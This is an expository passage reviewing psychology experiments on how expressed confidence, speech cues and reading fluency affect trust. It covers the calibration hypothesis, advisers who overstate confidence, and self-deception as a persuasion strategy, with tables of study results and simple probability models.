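In *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, Goupil and Aucouturier (2021) recorded 40 people alone, so that they had nobody to impress. A made-up word flashed on a screen for 16 milliseconds. Participants then said aloud which of two words they had seen and rated their confidence. Confident answers were louder, and their pitch rose and then fell, while the pitch of doubtful answers fell and then rose. When the researchers statistically separated confidence from accuracy, intonation varied with how sure the speakers felt, but loudness varied with whether they were right. A computer program that used only these sounds to tell right answers from wrong ones scored about 60% at best, compared with 50% for guessing.

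Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn (2026), in *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody*, found similarly weak links when 40 students learned Lithuanian words and said the English translations aloud. The table gives correlations across about 5,000 answers:

| Feature of the answer | Correlation with being right | Correlation with the speaker's stated confidence |
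|---|---|---|
| Louder voice | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Pitch rising towards the end | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Faster pronunciation | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Longer pause before answering | −0.37 | −0.16 |

The speakers' own confidence ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with being right. The length of the pause predicted accuracy almost as well, whereas loudness accounted for only about 1% of the variation in accuracy.

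In both experiments, participants pronounced their answers more slowly when they were sure, which contradicts the idea that confident people talk faster. The answers were single words, so the result may not apply to whole sentences. But listeners should probably pay more attention to how soon someone starts to answer than to how fast she talks.

### Quick answers

Most people treat a quick answer as a sure one, and in memory tasks they have good reason to. *The sound of accurate recognition memory decisions* (2025) found that the delay before speaking and the speed of speech helped predict whether a memory was correct, even after taking the speaker's confidence rating into account.

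What a quick answer means depends on the question. Someone who immediately says where the post office is has probably been there, but someone who immediately says how many people are in a large crowd has probably guessed. Goupil and Aucouturier cite two earlier studies in which observers could infer other people's confidence from response times only if they had experience of the task themselves. A traveller knows roughly how long it takes to remember the way to a post office, but she may have no idea how long a good doctor needs to interpret a scan.

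### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in a message. It depends on the reader as well as the text. Schwarz (2023) notes that a word can be easy to pronounce for speakers of one language and hard for speakers of another, and that a reader's colour vision affects how well letters stand out from the background.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to read. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, some in easily visible blue or red and others in less visible colours such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the easily visible statements true more often, but the effect was only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

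In two later online experiments, reported in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (2025), Aktepe and Heck found that people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to judge them true. An unexpected switch from hard to easy text, which some researchers thought was necessary for contrast to affect judgments of truth, made no difference either. After combining their data with published studies, they concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

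The effect of repetition is much better established. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated statements they had seen before as truer than new ones, by 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for small studies with weak results that appeared to be missing. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process. But repetition may also strengthen the links between ideas in memory, so that a statement fits better with what people already know. The effect is therefore only indirect evidence that fluency makes statements seem true.

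Trusting a familiar statement can be reasonable. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* points out that people tend to choose trustworthy friends and newspapers, so a statement they have heard or read before may well be more likely to be true than an unfamiliar one.

Fluency can also affect what readers think of an author. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports that most undergraduates admit to using more complicated words to seem intelligent. In three experiments that varied the complexity of texts, readers judged an author less intelligent when they read a more complex version, whatever the quality of the original essay. A font that was hard to read had the same effect. When a text was hard to read for an obvious reason unrelated to the author, readers overcorrected and judged the author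 more favourably.

Long words can still be a sign of expertise when the subject calls for them. Bower and colleagues cite research in which people used word length to tell doctors' advice from lay people's, and were often right. Oppenheimer studied needlessly long words, but a doctor may need to write "hypertension".

Fluency is different from expressed confidence. Printing a statement in yellow instead of blue can change how easy it is to read, but it doesn't change the statement's meaning or how sure its author sounds. "I'm not certain, but I think the post office is on the right" is easy to read and openly doubtful. A traveller who hears it three times may come to believe it more, even though the speaker is no surer than before. A contract can be full of certainty and still be almost unreadable. Adding hedges to a text therefore doesn't remove whatever influence its fluency has.

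### What remains in writing, and what it costs

Writing removes pitch, loudness and intonation, and usually hides how long the author took to answer. Goupil and colleagues suggest that some of the abilities people use to detect unreliable speakers may therefore be of little use online. Pulford and colleagues found no significant difference between pairs who typed and pairs who talked face to face, so the remaining cues can be enough when both people want the same outcome. The cues also differ in what a speaker needs to produce them:

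| Cue | Present in writing? | What it takes to produce |
|---|---|---|
| "Definitely", or no hedges | Yes | Almost nothing |
| A high probability or a precise figure | Yes | Almost nothing, unless someone checks |
| True specific details | Yes | Knowledge, or time to look them up |
| False specific details | Yes | Some imagination |
| Clear wording | Yes | Usually effort or writing skill |
| A firm voice | No | Some control of the voice |
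| A quick answer | Rarely | Knowledge, or a willingness to guess |

True details are the hardest of these signals to produce without knowledge, but readers who don't know the subject often can't tell them from false ones. Clear, detailed writing has usually taken a person some effort, which gave readers another reason to take it seriously. Bower and colleagues warn that fluency and detail are likely to mislead people about the usefulness of text from generative AI, which can read well and still contain unsupported statements.

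## What happens when a confident source proves wrong

Suppose the traveller follows the man's directions and finds a car park where the post office should be. Later she meets him again, and he confidently recommends a restaurant. His confidence may persuade her again, or she may remember the car park and trust him less than if he had said his directions were a guess.

The calibration hypothesis is that people who learn how accurate sources were come to prefer those whose confidence matched their accuracy. Psychologists who test it mostly use "calibrated" loosely, to mean confident when right and hesitant when wrong. They agree that confidence persuades, but they think this is because people presume a stranger is calibrated until they learn otherwise. The calibration hypothesis and the confidence heuristic therefore predict the same behaviour until people discover an error.

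### Witnesses who get a detail wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested the hypothesis in two experiments with college students, reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one of them, which involved two witnesses to a car accident. At first the students found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. The mistakes weren't about the accident, so the students must have taken them as evidence about the witnesses themselves.

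An invented example shows why this can be a sound inference. Suppose half of all witnesses are careful and half are careless, and both kinds sound sure equally often. Careful witnesses are wrong in 5% of their sure statements and 50% of their hesitant ones. Careless witnesses are wrong 40% of the time however they sound. If a witness makes a sure statement that proves false, the chance that he is careless rises from 50% to

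$$\frac{0.5\times 0.40}{0.5\times 0.40+0.5\times 0.05}\approx 0.89$$

After a hesitant error, it falls slightly, to 44%. A listener should then give a witness's next confident statement a 64% chance of being right if the witness's error was confident, and 79% if it was hesitant.

In 2008, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had participants choose between two witnesses who gave opposing accounts of an accident. Neither the witnesses' confidence nor their accuracy alone explained the choices. The researchers concluded that a witness's credibility depends on whether he had good reason to believe his own account.

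### Advisers who guess people's weight

People who read about imaginary witnesses lose nothing by believing the wrong one. Sah and colleagues tested the calibration hypothesis with participants who could win money by using advice well. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. They divided 100% probability among 14 ten-pound weight ranges. They then saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. Accurate answers earned them tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

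The advisers were fictional, but the researchers told participants that they had seen full-body pictures. Over the first five photographs, confident advisers said they were 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. Accurate advisers named the right band every time, while inaccurate ones missed by two to four bands. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. For the last five, every adviser named the right band without stating any confidence, and participants got no feedback. At the end they rated their adviser on six qualities, such as competence and reliability. The average ratings were:

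| | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Unconfident | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confidence raised the ratings of accurate advisers and lowered those of inaccurate ones, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. Accuracy affected these ratings more than confidence did, and it also affected how far participants followed the advice. The average weight of advice was 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, while confidence had no significant effect. Participants thus thought worse of an adviser who was confidently wrong than of one who was hesitantly wrong, but they did not follow the confident adviser noticeably less.

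A weight of 0.54 seems high for advisers who had been wrong five times in a row, but an estimate that was 20 or 30 pounds off may still have been better than some participants' own guesses. The measure may also have exaggerated the advisers' influence. Sah and colleagues divided the absolute size of each revision by the absolute distance to the advice, so a move away from the advice counted as a move towards it.

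### When checking costs something

The second study, with 377 participants and five photographs, varied the feedback. One group learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, another got no feedback, and a third could buy feedback before each photograph for one lottery ticket.

| | Free feedback | No feedback | Feedback for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility: accurate / inaccurate adviser | 4.34 / 2.69 | 3.34 / 3.40† | 3.35 / 3.06 |
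| Credibility: confident / unconfident adviser | 3.40 / 3.62† | 3.54 / 3.20 | no significant difference |
| Weight of advice: accurate / inaccurate adviser | 0.82 / 0.53 | 0.77 / 0.79† | no significant difference |
| Weight of advice: confident / unconfident adviser | 0.72 / 0.63† | 0.93 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.54 |

† Not statistically significant.

With free feedback, the lowest ratings again went to advisers who were confident and wrong, at 2.39 compared with 2.98 for those who were unconfident and wrong. Accurate advisers were rated almost as highly when they sounded unsure as when they sounded confident. Without feedback, participants moved their own estimates nearly all the way to a confident adviser's, whether or not the adviser was right.

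People who got no feedback were more cautious in rating an adviser than in following his advice. A confident, accurate adviser got a credibility rating of 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 with it, but had about the same influence either way (0.89 and 0.84). People may therefore know that they have no proof of an adviser's ability and still do what he recommends, perhaps because they have no better information.

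In the group that could buy feedback, 44% did so at least once. Participants bought it for an average of 1.58 of the five photographs if their adviser was unconfident, but 0.63 if he was confident. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to how often they bought it. Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers had a weight of 0.83 and unconfident ones 0.42. Among buyers, the weights were almost equal, at 0.67 and 0.68. This comparison doesn't prove that feedback removed the effect of confidence, because participants chose whether to buy it, and the buyers may have been more sceptical from the start.

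Refusing to buy feedback could be reasonable, since it cost one ticket and even a perfect estimate earned only two. But the price was the same for every adviser, so it can't explain why participants checked the confident ones less. Someone who believes an adviser's claim to be 95% sure will expect to learn little by checking him, so an overconfident adviser discourages the checks that would reveal his overconfidence.

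These results seem to conflict with those of Price and Stone, whose students saw how the stocks performed and still tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest two reasons besides the lack of money at stake. Both advisers were right on 18 of the 24 stocks, and on those the overconfident one looked closer to the truth. He was also only 15 percentage points more confident than the other, so the students may not have recognised him as overconfident.

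### Confidence as a commitment

In *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (2017), Vullioud, Clément and colleagues argue that listeners punish confident errors because confidence is a commitment signal, an expression that exposes the speaker to a penalty if the message proves false. It works somewhat like a money-back guarantee, except that the speaker risks his reputation instead of money. A shop that sells faulty kettles can't afford to offer such a guarantee, so customers have a reason to trust a shop that does.

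Some invented numbers show when this keeps speakers honest. Let g be the influence a speaker gains by sounding sure instead of hesitant, and c the reputation he loses when a confident error counts against him. If p is his chance of being right, and d is the chance that an error counts against him, sounding sure pays when

$$g > (1-p)\,d\,c$$

Suppose a speaker gains g = 1 by sounding sure and loses c = 10 whenever a confident error counts against him. If every such error counts, he should sound sure only when he is more than 90% likely to be right. If one in five counts, that threshold falls to 50%. If fewer than one in ten count, he gains by sounding sure about everything, and listeners can no longer use his tone to judge whether he is right.

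Vullioud and colleagues tested the account in four experiments. In three of them, participants got the same advice from a confident person and an unconfident one. Participants were more likely to follow the confident person, but once the advice proved bad, they trusted the unconfident person more.

That result fits the calibration hypothesis whether or not confidence is a commitment. In a more specific test, some participants chose between two advisers who differed in confidence, and others between two who differed in competence. They followed the more confident or the more competent one, and the advice turned out to be bad. Advisers followed for their confidence lost more trust than those followed for their competence. If participants had only been reacting to bad advice, both should have lost about the same amount.

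### Whether evidence can excuse an error

A speaker can have excellent evidence and still be wrong. In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) draw on the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who argues that trustworthy people keep their commitments and avoid making ones they can't keep. A witness who confidently names the wrong man has failed to keep a commitment to the truth of their claim, but it may have been reasonable to make if their evidence was good.

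They adapted a design from the 2008 witness research. Participants read statements from two witnesses to a car accident, who both identified the same man as a passenger. One witness was sure and the other was not. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose which one to believe. They did this three times: before learning whether the identification was right, after learning whether it was, and after learning how good the evidence for it had been. One group of 108 people learned that both witnesses were wrong, and another group of 109 learned that both were right.

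| What participants knew | Credibility of confident witness | Credibility of unconfident witness | Believed the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First group:** statements only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both named the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger had an identical twin who also knew the driver | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| **Second group:** statements only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both named the right man | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
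| Neither could have seen the passenger's face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

Learning about the twin restored most of the confident witness's credibility, but it remained slightly lower than at the start. The 2008 study found no such lasting loss. A confident witness who was right by luck finished with a lower rating (3.43) than one who was wrong for a good reason (4.07). Participants seem to have considered whether they could rely on the witness in future, and a lucky guess gave them little reason to think they could.

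The unconfident witness did not lose credibility for hesitating over a correct answer. This fits the commitment account, since a speaker who makes no commitment can't break one. But this leniency harms listeners if speakers learn that hedging is always safe, because people may ignore a well-founded answer when it is hedged.

The researchers also gave participants the excuse. Outside an experiment, a listener usually hears it from the person who made the mistake and has to judge whether it is true.

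Listeners may also consider how much anyone could know. Pozzi and Mazzarella cite research by Kominsky and colleagues, who found that people tend to believe a confident speaker about things that can be known, and a cautious or ignorant one about things that can't.

### Confidence shown without words

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that overconfident people who had shown their confidence mainly through voice and posture kept their standing after others saw their results. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) suspected that such people escape blame because they never make a definite claim. Someone who leans back in his chair and speaks loudly can later say that he wasn't confident about that particular task.

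In the first experiment, 444 people chose a partner for a paid round of guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Half read a statement from each candidate about a practice round. The confident candidate wrote that he had done better than the vast majority, and the cautious one wrote that he had probably scored below average. The other half watched videos in which the candidates talked about things like where they were from. The confident one spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average.

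A later experiment showed 536 people the same silent behaviour with different explanations. The confident candidate nodded and tapped a tablet smoothly, and the cautious one hesitated. Some participants believed that the candidates were taking the emotion test, and others that they were rating products. The table gives the share who chose the confident candidate before and after they learned that both had done badly on the test:

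| How the confident candidate showed confidence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Written claim about the test | 68% | 40% |
| Posture and voice while talking about himself | 69% | 67% |
| Gestures, apparently during the test | 83% | 47% |
| The same gestures, apparently while rating products | 77% | 63% |

Gestures protected the candidate only when they had no clear connection to the test. In another experiment, both candidates denied having been confident. Participants found the confident candidate's denial more believable if he had expressed his confidence through posture and voice (3.63 on a six-point scale) than if he had expressed it in writing (2.33).

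In the first experiment, the confident candidate's average desirability fell by 1.59 points if he had made a written claim and by 1.30 if he had only looked confident. An explicit admission of doubt protects a speaker's reputation if it proves correct, but a nervous manner doesn't. The cautious candidate's rating stayed at 3.19 if he had written that he probably scored below average, but fell from 3.07 to 2.45 if he had only looked timid. About two thirds of the difference between words and manner came from how participants treated the cautious candidate.

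### Learning whom to trust without feedback

The traveller often won't find out who was right. According to *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019), people can then use their own confidence in place of feedback. If she is certain that the bank is on Mill Street and a passer-by says it isn't, she will probably conclude that he doesn't know the town. She can conclude much less from his disagreement if she is only guessing.

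Suppose a question has two possible answers. If a listener is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they will agree with probability

$$P(\text{agree}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

They agree when both are right or both are wrong. The formula gives these rates of agreement with a good and a poor adviser:

| Listener's chance of being right | Adviser who is right 80% of the time | Adviser who is right 60% of the time |
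|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 95% | 77% | 59% |

Good and poor advisers agree with the listener almost equally often when she is nearly guessing, but their agreement rates differ by 18 percentage points when she has good reason to be sure. She can learn most about an adviser from the questions she is surest about, provided her confidence is a good guide to her accuracy.

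Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with a task in which two boxes of dots appeared for 160 milliseconds and participants judged which had more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time. After each answer, participants heard an adviser's recorded voice and could change their answer.

In the first experiment, 46 people got advice from four advisers, two of whom were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she sounded sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. All four sounded sure equally often. Half the participants learned after each trial whether their final answer was wrong. Both groups gave more weight to the more accurate advisers and to those whose confidence was informative, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups. With only 23 people in each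 group, the researchers could have missed a small difference.

The method breaks down when the adviser and the listener make the same mistakes. The second experiment, with another 46 people, included these two advisers:

| | Adviser who corrects errors | Adviser who shares errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the participant is right | 79% | 79% |
| Agrees when the participant is wrong | 17% | 83% |
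| Overall agreement | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

When the adviser who shared the participant's errors agreed with the participant, the participant was, if anything, slightly more likely to be wrong. Yet participants without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more, but not to advisers who were more accurate. Accurate advisers still influenced these participants' answers somewhat more, so people may have noticed accuracy more than they reported. Participants with feedback trusted accurate advisers more, but they also trusted advisers more for agreeing with them.

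The third experiment compared three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. One agreed mostly when the participant was sure, another agreed mostly when the participant was unsure, and the third agreed equally often in both cases. Participants who received no feedback rated the first adviser as most trustworthy, although the difference was statistically clear only between her and the third adviser. Participants who received feedback trusted the first adviser least.

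People who read the same newspapers may confirm each other's mistakes and trust each other more as a result. If someone corrects a belief they are sure of, that person will seem unreliable to them, and they are unlikely to change their minds without an outside check.

### Children and distracted adults

Tracking how a source's confidence relates to its accuracy takes some mental effort. Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, compared adults with children aged five and six. In the study's story, as Birch and colleagues describe it, two witnesses blame different boys for hitting a ball through a window. Both are sure, correctly, that the day was sunny. Both are wrong about the ball's colour, but one says she knows it was red and the other says "I think maybe" it was blue.

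Before learning the facts, children and adults mostly believed the witness who was sure of everything. Afterwards, the adults switched to the witness who had been hesitant about the colour, but the children did not. In a follow-up experiment, adults who did the task under mental load behaved like the children. Favouring the hesitant witness is much harder than remembering who sounded surest overall, because a listener has to remember what each witness said, how sure she sounded and whether she was right, and then combine these.

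Young children can learn to distrust a confident speaker if she is wrong often enough. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) showed 96 four- and five-year-olds videos of two women talking about animals. Half the children first saw one woman confidently make four obvious mistakes, such as saying that whales live in the ground, while the other hesitantly got the same facts right. The women then disagreed about unfamiliar animals, with the first still confident and the second still hesitant. Children who hadn't seen the earlier mistakes sided with the confident woman 59% of the time, compared with 41% for those who had.

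Among the children who had seen the mistakes, the younger half, up to about five years and one month, sided with the confident woman 49% of the time, compared with 32% for the older half. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the difference. When the researchers asked which woman had been right about the familiar animals, 35 of the 48 children answered correctly, and those who failed were spread fairly evenly across both age groups. The younger children may have known who had been right but found it hard to ignore the other woman's confident manner.

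Birch and colleagues showed their covered-box videos to 662 children aged 3 to 12. By about four, children preferred a confident speaker who had looked inside to one who hadn't. But even seven- and eight-year-olds did not distinguish a speaker who hesitated for a good reason from one who hesitated despite having seen the answer. Children probably succeed earlier in this task than in the window story because they can see that a speaker has no basis for her confidence, without having to compare several statements.

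### What correction requires

For a confident error to count against its source, the listener has to notice it, attribute it to the source and remember it the next time the source speaks. If n, a and r are the chances of these steps, each given that the previous one has happened, the chance d in the earlier formula is

$$d = n \times a \times r$$

If each step happens half the time, only one error in eight counts against the speaker. If g is 1 and c is 10, as before, he gains by sounding sure whenever his answer has more than a 20% chance of being right.

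How often people notice errors depends on the subject. The traveller discovers the car park within minutes, but a patient who recovers slowly may never know whether different advice would have helped. In most of the experiments described here, the researchers told participants about the errors, which probably makes correction look easier than it is.

People may not blame a confident source even when the error is obvious. A traveller who follows a man's directions and doesn't find the post office may decide that she took a wrong turn, or he may tell her that the post office has moved. A single bad result is also weak evidence against someone who gave a probability, because about one in five events that a well-calibrated source calls 80% likely will not happen.

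The experiments are least informative about memory. In their 2019 study, Tenney and colleagues reminded participants of the candidates' statements or showed them stills from the videos just before revealing the scores. A listener who learns of an error months later has to remember who made the claim, and how sure that person sounded, without such help.

A listener who does all of this still protects only herself unless the error also has consequences for the source. A village doctor who is confidently wrong will hear about it from her patients for years, so she has a reason to be more careful. A passer-by who never sees the traveller again has no such reason, and neither does someone who exaggerates on purpose and then moves on to new listeners. If an AI assistant is wrong, any such consequences would fall on the company that provides it.

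## How confidence is used to persuade and deceive

Listeners reward confidence, so people who lack the knowledge behind it have a reason to fake it. A salesman, a job candidate or a swindler can easily sound more certain by leaving out the word "probably".

### How exaggerators change what a sure tone means

Take the invented source from earlier, which sounds sure in 65 of every 100 answers and is right in 56 of those, or 86%. Now suppose that a share f of all sources sound sure about everything and are right with probability a. A listener who can't tell the two kinds apart should believe a sure answer with probability

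$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{sure})=\frac{0.56\,(1-f)+a f}{0.65\,(1-f)+f}$$

| Share of sources that always sound sure | Sure answers that are right, if exaggerators are right 70% of the time | Sure answers that are right, if exaggerators are right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86% | 86% |
| 25% | 81% | 74% |
| 50% | 76% | 64% |
| 75% | 73% | 56% |
| 100% | 70% | 50% |

Exaggeration works best when it is rare. If a source that is right 70% of the time is the first to exaggerate, listeners give its sure answers an 86% chance of being right, because honest sources' sure answers are right that often. When half of all sources exaggerate, a listener who has noticed gives a sure answer only a 76% chance, so the overestimate shrinks from 16 points to 6. This hurts honest sources, whose sure answers are still right 86% of the time but are now believed less than they should be. Their hesitant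 answers do even worse, because listeners keep rejecting them in favour of surer sources. An honest source that keeps losing listeners has a reason to start exaggerating too.

Several things discourage people from exaggerating. Errors can damage a speaker's reputation if listeners notice and remember them. Many people dislike lying, and some fear that their face or voice will give them away.

### Advisers who compete for buyers

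Competition can strengthen the temptation to overstate confidence. Suppose four advisers each believe their forecast has a 70% chance of being right, and a buyer will pay whoever sounds surest. An adviser who says 75% gets the sale until a rival says 80%. An adviser with no rivals only has to sound sure enough for the buyer to think the forecast is worth paying for.

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, had advisers try to sell their advice in two experiments. In one, the advisers competed with other sellers, and in the other, each adviser had a single customer. Advisers were overconfident in both experiments, and more so when they competed. Their overconfidence helped them sell. Radzevick and Moore blame much of this overconfidence on the buyers, who reward confidence and do too little to punish errors.

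If buyers are to blame for advisers' overconfidence, advisers should become more careful when buyers punish it. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, tested this with 216 people recruited online. For each of ten unnamed stocks, they saw a year of monthly prices, predicted whether the next price would be above or below a reference price, and stated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Half kept their answers private. The other half acted as advisers. A partner saw each adviser's confidence and could then pay a small fee to see the prediction. Each sale earned the adviser a ticket in a $50 raffle.

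The partner was really a computer program, modelled on the choices of 101 earlier participants. After every round, advisers learned whether they had been right and whether they had made a sale. In the first round, each extra percentage point of confidence raised the odds of a sale by 5%. After that, confidence made no difference if the adviser's last prediction had been right. If it had been wrong, each point of confidence in that prediction lowered the odds by 5%, so the odds for an adviser who had been wrong at 90% confidence were about 36% of the odds for one who had been wrong at 70%.

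Across both groups, participants' average confidence was 81%, but only 53% of their predictions were right. Advisers were more overconfident than private participants by about a third of a standard deviation, and the gap was about as large in the tenth round. Private participants became slightly less confident after a wrong prediction and advisers did not, but this difference between the groups was not statistically clear.

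The advisers' overconfidence was losing them money. An adviser who lowered his confidence by about 14 points from the average would have raised his chance of a sale in the next round by 11%. But this was hard to learn in ten rounds, because the program's choices also varied at random, as people's do. Van Zant accepts that advisers might learn if buyers punished overconfidence every time. Only 16 advisers experienced a very strong link between their overconfident errors and lost sales, too few to show whether they had adjusted. Learning this is usually harder in ordinary life, where a financial adviser may wait years to find out that a forecast was wrong.

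Two further experiments examined why advisers inflate their confidence. In one, 362 people made five stock predictions as advisers, then privately reported their confidence in the same predictions and were paid for honest figures. When advising, some stated the chance "that I can accurately tell you" whether the stock would rise, which draws attention to the adviser's skill. Others stated the chance that the stock would end above or below the reference price, which draws attention to the stock. Advisers were significantly more overconfident than they were in private only when the wording emphasized their skill.

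In the other experiment, 220 people used the wording about skill. Those who could earn raffle tickets through sales claimed more confidence as advisers than they later reported in private, by about half a standard deviation. Those who could not were, if anything, slightly less confident as advisers than in private. This counts against the kinder explanation that advisers overstate their confidence because buyers find a definite answer more useful, since advisers with that motive should exaggerate even when they can't earn tickets.

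These advisers seem to have exaggerated deliberately, since they lowered their figures as soon as they were rewarded for honesty. But they were still badly overconfident in private. In the experiment with two wordings, average confidence across both roles was 76% and accuracy was 54%. Participants therefore exaggerated for an audience on top of a large overconfidence that was apparently sincere.

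### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that some of this sincere error may help people persuade others, and he developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel in 2011. A liar has to keep in mind both what he believes and what he wants others to believe. The effort may make him slow to answer, and his nerves may show in his face. Someone who has convinced himself has no conflicting belief to hide, and he may also be spared the discomfort of lying.

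According to the theory set out in *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019), a person who expects to have to persuade others looks for information that flatters him, which makes him more confident and therefore more persuasive. But he then bases his own decisions on false beliefs. A man who convinces himself that he is an excellent driver may get a job driving a lorry, and then take a bend too fast. Self-deception would be worthwhile only where the benefit of persuading others exceeds such harm.

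If the self-deception theory is right, expecting an audience should make people privately more confident, even when they would earn more by being accurate, whereas mere pretending should change only what they say aloud.

### A test with mock job interviews

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested both halves of the theory, whether the prospect of persuading makes people surer and whether being surer makes them persuasive. The experiment, with 288 people in Munich, went as follows:

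1. Participants had ten minutes to solve up to 15 visual puzzles from an intelligence test. The computer ranked them within anonymous groups of four.
2. Half of them, the contestants, learned that they would later meet four "employers" face to face and could earn €15 by convincing one that they were among the top two in their group. The other half, the control group, heard nothing about this yet.
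3. Everyone privately stated the chance that they were in the top two. The payment rule gave them the best chance of a €3 prize if they stated what they really believed.
4. Everyone saw a coloured ball drawn by the computer. For someone in the top two it was black with a probability of 75%, and for anyone else 25%. Participants then stated their belief again.
5. The control group became the employers. Each contestant told four of them, one at a time, "I believe that my performance was in the top 2", adding a percentage of their choice. Contestants said nothing else, and the employer had a few seconds to look at them.
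6. Employers estimated each contestant's chance of being in the top two, and could earn €10 if their estimates were accurate.

The first private beliefs test whether people deceive themselves. A follow-up experiment with 400 people repeated this part:

| | Control group's average belief | Contestants' average belief |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Follow-up | 54.4% | 60.8% |

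Half of each group of four is in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50%. The control group was already too confident, and the prospect of the interviews added another four to six percentage points. Over both experiments the effect was about 0.3 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the difference was no longer statistically significant without one member of the control group, who had put his or her chance at 5%. The follow-up makes the effect more credible. It also found that the effect was stronger among people who thought confidence would help in the interviews, and found no sign that participants were trying to ease their guilt about lying or to look consistent to the experimenters.

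The balls make it possible to test whether confidence persuades. Confident people may also differ from others in looks or charm, so simply comparing their ratings would prove little. But chance decided which of two equally good contestants saw a black ball. By Bayes' rule, a contestant who started out 60% confident should become 82% confident after a black ball and 33% confident after a red one. The interview script gave contestants no way to mention the ball.

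Employers rated contestants who had seen a black ball 5.7 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than equally successful contestants who had seen a red one. Each extra point of private confidence raised the employer's rating by 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). The percentage that the contestant stated explained only a small part of this effect. When the researchers held that percentage constant, the effect fell to 0.29, so employers were also responding to something in how the contestants looked or sounded.

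These figures suggest that self-deception has a modest benefit. If the prospect of an interview raises private confidence by 4.2 points, and each of those points raises the employer's evaluation by 0.32 points, a contestant gains about 1.3 points out of 100. That could decide a close contest, but it would rarely make a weak candidate look like a strong one. The benefit may be larger in a real interview, because these contestants had only a few seconds and one fixed sentence in which to use their confidence.

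### People who choose their own evidence

Soldà and colleagues examined how people come to believe a flattering view of their own performance. About 600 Americans took a 30-question general-knowledge test online, and 100 students in Australia later took a similar one in a laboratory. Half then estimated their score, with rewards for accuracy, before writing a short essay to persuade reviewers that they had done well. The other half wrote the essay first. Participants didn't know about the second of these tasks until they had finished the first.

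Some participants could first choose ten questions and see whether they had answered them correctly. The first two rows of the table give the average error in people's estimates of their own scores. The last two rows compare the share of correct answers among the questions they chose with the share in the whole test.

| | Estimated score first | Wrote persuasive essay first |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated minus real score, online | −1.4 questions | −0.6 questions |
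| Estimated minus real score, laboratory | −1.6 questions | +1.3 questions |
| Chosen questions compared with whole test, online | −11.9 points | 0.0 points |
| Chosen questions compared with whole test, laboratory | −4.5 points | +11.9 points |

People who had to write a persuasive essay rated their own performance higher than the other group rated theirs, both in the laboratory and online. They overestimated their scores only in the laboratory. Online, both groups underestimated their scores, but the essay writers did so by less.

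The laboratory and online results also differed in which questions people chose to check. In the laboratory, essay writers checked questions they had mostly got right, as the theory predicts. Online, their choices were representative of the whole test, while people paid for accuracy picked harder questions. Picking harder questions is sensible, because people learn little from checking answers they already know. The prospect of persuading others may therefore have made people less self-critical without making them seek flattery. The researchers also expected the difference in confidence to be larger among people who could choose their feedback, but they found no clear evidence of this.

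Here too, more confident participants were more persuasive. In the combined data from people who chose their own feedback, each additional question that participants believed they had got right raised the reviewers' guess by 0.63 questions. The online data alone showed no statistically significant effect. The estimate also assumes that the order of the tasks affected the essays only through confidence, but participants who wrote first may have put more effort into their essays. And since they stated their beliefs after writing, arguing for their own ability could have helped convince them. Schwardmann and van der Weele avoided that problem by asking participants for their beliefs before any of them had tried to persuade anyone.

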